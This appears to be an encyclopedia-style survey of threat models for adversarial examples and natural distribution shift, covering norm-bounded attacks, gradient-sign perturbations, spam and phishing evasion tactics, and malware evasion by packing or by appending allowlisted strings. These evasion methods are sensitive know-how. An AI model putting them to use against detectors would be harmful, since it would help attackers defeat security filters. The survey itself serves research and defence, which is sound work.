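# Threat models for test-time adversarial examples and their relation to natural distribution shift

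## Adversarial examples, threat models and distribution shift

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Examples include a spam email worded to get past a filter and a photograph of a panda with pixels altered so that a program labels it a gibbon. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Inputs also change without an attacker, because people use a model in conditions that differ from those in which they collected its training data. Researchers call this natural distribution shift. Either kind of change can make an accurate model fail, and a defence against one does not necessarily help against the other. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though older work covers filters for spam, phishing and malicious software.

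### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as a picture stored as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual starting point for learning such a function from labelled data, which consists of a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of inputs and correct labels, a loss function, and a set of candidate functions. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. It is close to zero when the classifier puts nearly all its confidence on y, and large when it puts that confidence on other classes. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

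Training uses the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, so the training program can repeatedly move every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x, which gives, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would make the classifier's answer worse. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, works out which pixel changes would raise the probability of "cat", and alters the picture slightly in that direction.

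Test error is the share of labelled inputs held back from training that the trained classifier gets wrong. Developers use it to predict how the classifier will perform after deployment, but the prediction is reliable only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test data. This assumption fails when someone deliberately picks inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and it can fail by accident when the season or the camera changes.

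### A broad and a narrow definition

The literature has no single definition of an adversarial example. The broad definition comes from the 2017 OpenAI article and covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They noted that, under this definition, the input only has to come from an adversary. It need not be special in any other way or resemble an earlier, innocent input. In 2005, for instance, spammers began to put their message inside an attached picture, where filters that read text could not find it. This was not a small change to a legitimate email, but it fits the broad definition.

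In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an input that the model classifies correctly, altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first observed such errors in deep networks, and named them, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted to understand what the networks had learned, rather than test their security, and searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted label. According to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), they expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that a person could barely perceive. On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the images hard to read still left accuracy at 51%, while much smaller designed changes reduced it to 0%.

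The narrow sense remains common. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one. This is a reasonable description of a puzzling property of neural networks, but it is too restrictive as a description of what attackers do. Biggio and Roli list the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed among the field's misconceptions. An attacker who may change an input up to some limit has no reason to make a smaller change when a larger one within that limit would make the error more certain. The broad definition, which includes small-change examples as a special case, therefore suits security questions better.

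Attacks of this kind also predate the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli trace them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable. Gradient-based attacks also arose independently in security research. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors.

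*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, divides attacks by the stage at which they occur. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with training, for example by inserting or altering some of the training data, so that the resulting model is faulty. In a test-time attack, also called evasion, the attacker changes only the inputs to a finished model. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. Adversarial examples in the ordinary sense are used only at test time and require no access to the developer's data or training computers.

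### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers measure the size of a change to a picture with a norm. Let δ be the list of differences between the altered picture and the original. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest absolute difference in the list. The Euclidean norm, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Research on small changes usually assumes the norm-bounded threat model, in which the attacker receives a random test input and may change it by any δ whose norm is at most a fixed limit ε.

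A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels shows how much the choice of norm matters. It has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. On this scale, standard image files store values in steps of 1/255. For images of this size, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defended models, uses a limit of 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. If an attacker changes every number by 8/255, about 0.031, the change is exactly at the maximum-norm limit, but its Euclidean length is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit.

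Conversely, an attacker who changes a single number by 0.5, half the range from dark to bright, stays within the Euclidean limit but makes a change sixteen times the maximum-norm limit. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the picture, keeping its Euclidean length at 0.5, each number could move by only about 2.3/255. The two limits therefore permit different sets of pictures, neither of which contains the other, so a claim of robustness at a given ε means little unless it names the norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless treats the Euclidean limit of 0.5 as the weaker threat, which is fair as a summary of how much damage known attacks do within each limit.

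*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes can have so large an effect. In the simplest case, a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n inputs by a weight and adding up the results. The attacker raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative. Every change then raises the score, and if the weights have average size m, the total rise is ε × m × n. No input moves by more than ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 96 times the average size of the weights. Random noise doesn't have this effect because it raises the score through some inputs and lowers it through others, and these changes largely cancel.

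A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one near any given input for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

Here L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves each pixel by ε in that direction. For a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, where the formula gives the exact worst case, error rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. That ε would be large for colour photographs, but people can still read the digits easily.

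### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker's best change under a stated threat model. For a norm-bounded attacker, a test example (x, y) counts towards robust accuracy only if the model predicts y at x + δ for every permitted δ.

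Croce and colleagues note that computing exactly how many inputs withstand every permitted change is intractable in general, so evaluators run known attacks and count the inputs that survive. This count is an upper bound on the true number, because every error an attack finds is real, but a better attack may find more. Their benchmark runs AutoAttack, a package of four attacks applied in sequence, and also accepts lower figures from attacks that outsiders tailor to a particular defence.

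On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes, the RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinary model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The top entry has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy figures are provisional because stronger attacks can lower them. One defence from 2020 scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% when evaluators attacked it harder. The choice of attacks can also change which model ranks first. Bunzel uses AutoAttack alone and names a model with 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust, but a further attack reduced that model's accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second on RobustBench.

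These figures apply to an attacker with a great deal of information. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute its gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see some response, which may be a confidence score or just a label. Intermediate cases are called grey-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks more practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test worst cases.

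A black-box attacker can train a substitute model on the labels that the target returns, use the substitute's gradients to craft adversarial inputs, and send those inputs to the target. OpenAI reported that the target very often misclassifies them too. Biggio and Roli add that real attackers always have some knowledge of the target. Anyone trying to evade a malware detector knows what the detector is for, and must at least find out what sorts of features it examines, since changing anything else does not affect its output.

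### Changes that nobody designed

Natural distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment data that nobody designed to fool the model. Suppose a phone app has learned to name household objects from daylight photographs, with each object upright and in its usual room. A user might then point it at a kettle lying on its side on a bed, or use it in the evening under a yellow lamp. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, include changes in scene composition, types of object and lighting as examples. The shift can also be much less obvious. One of their test sets is a second attempt at collecting ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which much of the field relies, and all 78 ordinary models they tried did worse on it than on the original.

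Researchers create synthetic corruptions by applying noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy file compression to existing pictures. These alterations are easy to define and repeat, which makes them convenient stand-ins for bad weather or cheap cameras. Researchers do not choose them by searching for the model's weak points, so Croce and colleagues score corruptions by average accuracy over types and severities. Robust accuracy, by contrast, depends on the worst permitted change to each picture. Taori and colleagues use "synthetic" more broadly, for every deliberate modification of an image, including adversarial ones, and reserve "natural" for unmodified photographs.

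Zhao observes that a guarantee of robustness may need a threat model that natural distribution shift does not imply. This raises three questions for anyone deciding how to protect a deployed classifier. The first is when a test-time attack is realistic, since an attacker needs both a reason to cause an error and the means to do it. The second is whether natural change matters more than attack, which would make robustness useful mainly where inputs drift on their own. The third is how well adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst permitted changes to its training inputs, protects against attacks the developers planned for, attacks they did not plan for, and changes that involve no attacker.

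## What a threat model specifies

The claim that a classifier is robust means little without a description of the attacker. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing attack success rates measured under different threat models. Gilmer and colleagues describe a threat model as the rules of a game between an attacker and a defender. The rules specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and starting point. They also specify who moves first and whether the game is repeated.

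### The rules of the game

The attacker's goal may be a specific error or any error. A targeted attack on an animal classifier must make it label a picture of a cat as, say, a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any label except "cat". With two-class detectors, most attackers care about only one of the two possible errors. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues note in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that "evasion" in ordinary security work means getting a malicious item classed as benign, whereas machine-learning papers use the word for any error that an attacker causes at test time.

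The terms "white-box" and "black-box" do not state precisely what an attacker knows, because papers define them differently. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found conflicting definitions. One paper uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not its training data, while another calls nearly the same attacker "grey-box". Under one definition of "black-box", the attacker has no similar data, while under another the attacker has models already trained for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. Usage still varies. Vassilev and colleagues include the training data in white-box knowledge, but *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) lists the architecture,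 parameters, defence, loss function and gradients, but not the training data.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, offer a more exact scheme for image classifiers. They divide an attacker's possible knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence, and rank the items by what an attacker could work out from them. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute its confidence scores for any input, and can read the label off the scores, so parameters rank at least as high as scores, and scores at least as high as labels. In the published attacks they surveyed, information about the model had by far the largest effect on success, but attackers who lacked it could do almost as well if they knew enough about the training data or the training process.

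Rankings of this kind also provide a check on published results. A stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one, so a defence cannot actually be more robust against the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for reported results that suggest otherwise, such as higher accuracy under white-box than under black-box attack. The usual explanation is that the white-box attack got stuck before it found the errors.

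How much knowledge to grant the attacker is partly a matter of judgement. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports successful attacks on seven published defences, recommends granting at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries, since a defence should not depend on withholding them. Gilmer and colleagues are more willing to limit the attacker when the system already does. For example, a social media site might ban a user at the first pornographic upload, so an attacker there could not send thousands of test pictures.

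The starting point is the input the attacker begins with, if there is one. Research on small changes usually assumes a random test input, but many real attackers can choose. A spammer may need to deliver one particular message, or may only need to get any advertisement through. Suppose that a suitable change exists for only 5% of starting pictures. An attacker given one random picture succeeds 5% of the time, while one who can try 100 unrelated pictures in private has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, lets the attacker choose the source picture. It treats its measured success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could test many variants before posting one.

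The order in which the attacker and defender move can matter more than any of these. If spammers use a program that scatters random dots over their picture advertisements without taking account of any particular filter, the pictures come from a fixed probability distribution. The defender can collect a few thousand of them, label them as spam and retrain the filter, so defending against the attack is an ordinary learning problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this holds for any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model. If the attacker instead moves second and computes the dots from the filter's gradients, there is no fixed distribution to learn, because each retrained filter leads to different dots.

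Researchers have wasted a good deal of effort because of confusion about whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Several groups proposed detectors that recognised adversarial examples by their statistical traces, which works if the attacker has already committed to a method. Other researchers then designed attacks to evade these detectors and, by Vassilev and colleagues' count, got past ten of them. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided this cycle. A detector that fails as a proactive defence, which has to anticipate attacks, could still be useful as a reactive defence against attacks already in circulation.

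Most real attackers and defenders face each other repeatedly, so both can learn. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they developed against deployed systems with millions of users. The attacks seldom worked at the first attempt, even though the researchers had full access to the systems and knew every software component and all the model's parameters. A system that stops answering after several suspicious inputs can therefore make an attack much harder without any change to the model. Benchmark scores don't reflect this, because a benchmark fixes the attacker's abilities in advance and neither side adapts.

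### Five kinds of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues combine the starting point and the permitted changes into five kinds of input that an attacker may submit.

| Kind of input | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A random input | A person cannot tell the result from the original | A panda photograph with invisible pixel changes |
| Content-preserving change | A random input | The content stays the same, however obvious the change | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
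| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | A person would take it for a real input | A harmless-sounding voicemail that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It carries a certain content or still does its job | A spam email that delivers its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | None | Anything a thief holds up to a stolen phone with face recognition |

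The five kinds cannot be strictly ranked from weak attackers to strong ones. A boxing match filmed off a television screen, for example, preserves its content but is easy to distinguish from the original broadcast. The requirements also depend on who else sees the input. Viewers of the pirated match are on the attacker's side and will tolerate a strange border, whereas a person who hears the voicemail must not become suspicious. With malicious software there may be no human observer, and the program only has to keep working. Physical limits, such as having to print or wear the altered object, can also apply to any of the five.

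The panda photograph is a research demonstration. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. Subtle changes can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can usually try a visible one or start from another input. Research has nevertheless concentrated on changes to a given input. According to Fenaux and Kerschbaum, work on image classifiers historically covered indistinguishable and content-preserving changes, and has only recently extended to non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs.

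### The model and the system around it

Apruzzese and colleagues report that threat models in this field usually have four headings: goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The first two correspond to the rules above, except that the goals include stealing a model or extracting private training data as well as causing errors. Capabilities are what the attacker can access, such as the training data, the inputs or the outputs. Strategy is how the attacker uses their knowledge and capabilities to reach the goal. For example, an attacker who knows everything about a neural network may compute gradients, and one who can write to the training data may plant a backdoor. The scheme covers more types of attack than the five kinds of input do, but it has no separate heading for the starting point or the order of play, so authors who follow it can easily leave these unstated.

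They mainly object that researchers apply the scheme to a model, when the attacker faces a whole system. They illustrate this with Facebook's defences against spam, which have four layers. Someone who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link must first avoid looking like an automated program, which rules out sending thousands of test queries in a short time. The second layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, and the third looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth contains the image and text classifiers that research papers usually attack. A blocked attacker typically cannot tell which layer was responsible.

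All four headings therefore need to cover every component. An attacker who knows the model perfectly but knows nothing about the preprocessing (the steps that prepare an input for the model) has only limited knowledge of the system. A threat model should also specify what the system returns to the attacker, such as a label, a label with a score, or nothing.

Looking at the whole system can also reveal weaknesses that the model alone does not have. In one attack that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, preprocessing turns the submitted picture into a picture of something else, so the attack succeeds even though the model correctly labels what it receives. Evtimov and colleagues found that many vulnerabilities in deployed systems came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

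The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is close to the four-heading scheme. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities include control of the training data, the test inputs, the model or the source code, and the ability to send queries. The taxonomy has no heading for the starting point or the order of play, so a reader cannot tell from the label "white-box evasion" whether the attacker chose the original picture. It also keeps fairly close to the narrow sense of "adversarial example", which it describes as a modified test sample similar to the original, for example according to a distance metric. For text and security data it adds other constraints, such as preserving the meaning of a sentence or producing network traffic that could actually occur.

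### Where the norm-bounded threat model fits

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences assume the norm-bounded threat model, often without stating it. In these papers, the attacker is given a random starting point, must stay within the limit ε, moves after the defender, and can aim for either a specific error or any error. Evtimov and colleagues call this threat model "standard". The white-box version was still in use in November 2026, when *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* called it "established".

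Of the five kinds of input, the indistinguishable change comes closest, and a small enough ε does guarantee that nobody will notice the difference. But a change can exceed the usual limits on ε and still be hard to notice. If a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels is black on the left half and white on the right, a person would hardly see the boundary move one pixel to the side. Yet the move changes all 96 colour values in one column of 32 pixels by 1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The maximum norm of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, and the Euclidean norm is √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the usual limit of 0.5. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations.

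Images at the same distance from an original can also look very different from one another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm, spread over the whole photograph, was imperceptible. A classifier should keep its label when the noise is added and change it when the pineapple replaces the bird, but a Euclidean limit must permit both changes or neither. The same problem arises wherever the object of interest is small, because covering a small object takes only a small change.

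In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) say that the usual norms do not correlate with human judgement. They collected human ratings of adversarial images and used them to test fifteen possible replacements. Human judgement is hard to match partly because the visibility of a change depends on the viewer as well as the images. Gilmer and colleagues note that it depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

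One proposed replacement for a norm is a distance that a neural network computes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS, which passes both pictures through a network and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. LPIPS agrees with people better than a norm does on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can exploit it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs of pictures that look different to people but are close under LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examined the opposite failure, in which an imperceptible change to a picture changes which of two pictures a metric rates as more similar to a third. A learned distance may still be a better limit than a norm, but it is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, as are the classifiers it would help to test.

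### Small changes that alter the true label

A norm limit can also permit changes that alter what a picture shows, although robust accuracy assumes that none do. Tramèr and colleagues tested this assumption on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. In one example, they turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and models trained to resist small changes still classified it as a 3.

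Every picture has a smallest change that would give it a different true label. An ε below the size of that change leaves out harmless changes with a larger norm, such as the one-pixel shift, while an ε above it trains the model to keep the old label on pictures that now show something else. No value of ε avoids both problems unless the distance agrees with human labelling, meaning that every picture is closer to all pictures with the same label than to any picture with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because it would let you classify any new picture by keeping one example of each class and using the label of the nearest.

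In their experiment, a program searched the training images for a different digit that closely resembled the original after small rotations, shifts or changes of size. It then altered the original to match that image as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one. At a maximum-norm limit of 0.4, the label changed for 37% of the digits altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

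They then tried a defended model with a mathematical guarantee that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but accuracy in it means agreement with the original labels, even where people now see a different digit. An undefended network agreed with people more often than any defended model in the comparison. Where the program had changed the human label at 0.4, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, against 16% for a model adversarially trained with a limit of 0.3.

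A limit of 0.4 is very large, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same flat grey. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which defences had achieved strong robustness to large changes. For CIFAR-10, they cite evidence that label-changing attacks become a problem at limits of around 25/255 to 32/255. A few defences have aimed for limits that large, but the usual limit is 8/255. A smaller limit reduces the problem but may not remove it. On MNIST, even models trained with limits below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than the undefended network.

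### Large changes that preserve the content

Gilmer and colleagues tested the opposite case, also on handwritten digits, using the best defended model of the time, which nobody had managed to break within its maximum-norm limit of 0.3. They imagined an attacker who must keep the digit recognisable but doesn't care whether the alteration is obvious, like someone trying to get a prohibited photograph past an automatic filter. Their attack changed only the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps away from a bright one, and reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

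They also tried a much cruder method, drawing a line across the picture at a random angle. This requires no knowledge of the model's parameters, architecture or training data, only the ability to try repeatedly. The median number of attempts before the model made an error was 6.

Both results are consistent with the claim made for the defence, which covered only changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, but they show that the claim implies little about an attacker with a slightly different task. A larger ε would not have helped. The background changes were so large in every norm that a limit wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits, and the model would have had to give the same answer to all of them.

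### The norm ball as a toy problem

One reply to these objections is that the norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of an original, was never meant to describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended it as a toy problem in their 2014 paper. Testing a classifier on new inputs normally requires people to label them. But if every picture very close to a labelled one has the same label, a computer can score a model on countless new pictures without more human labelling. The hope was that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to harder ones.

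The reply is a fair defence of the norm ball as basic research. A well-informed attacker with more freedom can still make tiny changes, so a model that fails on them cannot be secure against that attacker. The results also matter outside security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning separate from ordinary accuracy, because small changes can reduce a model that outperforms people to random guessing.

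The norm-bounded toy problem has been less successful as a route to security. Gilmer and colleagues observed in 2018 that the best solutions essentially optimised the norm-bounded score directly and did not seem to work under other threat models. Scoring defences was also harder than the problem's designers had hoped, since by 2018 later attacks had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

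*Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, describes progress on small changes as slow, but argues that the newer problems are worse because they are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. This gives some support for keeping a problem with exact rules. However, a high score on that problem is evidence of a particular system's security only if a separate argument shows that its attackers are limited to small changes.

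## When a test-time attack is a realistic threat

Almost every classifier makes errors that an attacker could find, but for many classifiers nobody has a good reason to look. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask whether someone with a given goal would really prefer to attack the model over a method that involves no machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues treat this as a question of economics, since real attackers weigh the effort against the reward. Taken together, their arguments imply five conditions for a realistic test-time attack:

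1. Someone gains from the model's error.
2. The gain survives human review, if a person later looks at the input.
3. No cheaper route gives the attacker the same result.
4. The attacker controls the input and learns enough from the system's responses to find out what works.
5. The attack earns more than it costs, including labour and the risk of getting caught.

The conditions apply to adversarial examples in the broad sense, which includes crude alterations as well as those computed from gradients. There is plenty of evidence that people attack deployed models, but very little that they use gradients to do it.

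### Six scenarios

A pirated sports stream meets all five conditions. The pirate attracts viewers who have not paid for the match. A human reviewer would recognise it at once, but the stream only has to stay up until the match ends. The pirate can see whether the stream is still running and so learn which changes to the video work. Gilmer and colleagues note that such attacks already happen and usually rely on large, obvious changes.

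Image spam is just as realistic. The spammer wants a person to see the picture, so human review is no obstacle once the message passes the filter, and sending another variant costs almost nothing. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on spam as a model for research on defences. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley noticed that spammers were misspelling words that filters associate with spam, and built a filter to withstand this. The filter still made errors, but it addressed an attack that people were actually using.

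Malware authors also have an obvious motive and control every byte of their files, which nobody inspects by eye. They can often test their work in private because antivirus companies sell their products to home users. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes how researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance and found a list the vendor used to avoid false alarms. Adding strings from that list to malicious files made the product classify them as benign. Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust training, but consider it one of the few workable remedies here.

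Malware authors may have an easier way to evade detection than crafting adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues say that packing, which uses an off-the-shelf tool to obscure a program's contents, gets malware past modern antivirus systems without any machine learning. According to Gilmer and colleagues, companies often deploy statistical malware detectors even though they assume a motivated attacker could fool them. These detectors can still catch known malware from unsophisticated authors or help send suspicious files to the right analyst.

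The altered stop sign, a common motivating example in research on small changes, is a much less realistic threat. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking it down works in any light and from any angle, and requires no expertise. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs however robust its classifier is. A subtle alteration might stay in place longer and be easier to deny, and Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge these advantages of inconspicuous attacks. But the attacker would have to make it work on a car whose software they may not be able to test, and it is hard to see who would profit.

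Human review is the main obstacle to attacks on number plates and cheques. A driver might alter a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs, and anyone wrongly fined can challenge the fine. Gilmer and colleagues think the driver would prefer something that also defeats a human reader, such as a reflective spray, a retractable cover or fake mud. Similarly, an altered cheque might make a cash machine read a larger amount than the one written on it, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller notices the mismatch. An old-fashioned forgery avoids this problem because it fools the teller as well as the machine.

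Another easy method for an attacker who can choose among unrelated inputs is to submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against small changes increase the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs should count as making the system less secure, unless its designers can show otherwise.

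Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with this in a separate subsection. He argues that how often errors occur matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A one-step gradient attack produces an error from nearly any starting picture, however rare the resulting pictures are in ordinary use. He recommends choosing a model based on how often its designers expect an attacker to be present, since "always" and "never" are both usually unrealistic. The two views differ mainly over the attacker's starting point. An attacker who can use any input has little need for gradients, but one who must get a particular picture past the model may have no use for its errors on other pictures.

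### What phishers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in practice, starting with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then worked with a security company whose product detects phishing pages, which imitate a real website to steal passwords. The product uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare layouts and find login forms. If the combined score is uncertain, it sends the page to a human analyst. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs for the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the authors looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped after finding 100 candidates in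 about 4,600 pages, and analysed what had confused the detector.

| Tactic | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

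The counts total 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Most of the tactics need only basic image editing, and phishers have used some of them for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that phishers do try to evade image classifiers, with some success, but that their methods have little in common with gradient attacks. They say they cannot be certain, because a finished page makes it extremely hard to tell whether its author computed gradients or made an educated guess.

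The study covered only pages on which the detector was uncertain. An ideal adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would never have reached the analysts' queue. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tactics are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent.

The roughly 4,500 pages that the authors set aside differed from anything in the training data, for example because a company had introduced a new logo or changed its background pictures. Among the inputs that confused this detector, these unfamiliar pages outnumbered possible adversarial examples by about 45 to 1.

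### Two contests

Researchers often measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries it sends to the target. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure with data from a public contest in 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code so that each page looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Each detector returned a phishing probability, and a page evaded it by scoring below 0.1. Four teams reached the maximum of 70 evasions, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had used.

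| Rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as the third-placed one. But one person produced the third-placed attack in 12 days, while the winners were two security specialists who finished on the last day of a 42-day contest. If all the elapsed time counts as work, the winners spent 84 person-days against 12. This probably overstates the difference, since the winners said they had waited to see how others did, but nobody recorded their hours. The fourth-placed team sent far more queries, but probably automated them and did little work by hand.

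The winners first considered copying the detectors by querying them heavily, but changed their plan because the rules rewarded making fewer queries. An attacker would have no such reason to limit queries to a system that takes no action against repeated queries. If a system blocks users after a few suspicious inputs, the attacker needs the specialist knowledge that the winners had. Whether a given number of queries is practical therefore depends on the target.

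A malware contest in 2020 gave a similar result. In the first round, teams submitted detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware in a hidden test set, with at most 1% false alarms. In the second round, attackers received 50 malicious programs to disguise without breaking them. The winning detector was designed for attackers who would query it and adapt, and it stopped 77% of the submitted malware. But the winning attackers got all their samples past every detector by embedding each malicious program inside another program. They said this simple, known technique had made more complex methods unnecessary.

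### Layers of defence at Facebook

Facebook's defences against spam show how a company can force attackers to work harder without making any single model more robust. The four layers described earlier check for automation, illegitimate access, abnormal activity and prohibited content. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the layers share information. For example, if the access layer flags an account as suspicious but with too little confidence to block it, the activity layer can allow that account fewer actions. A separate component then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, require proof that the user is human or wait. The same post can draw different responses on different occasions, so an attacker has trouble working out which change made the difference.

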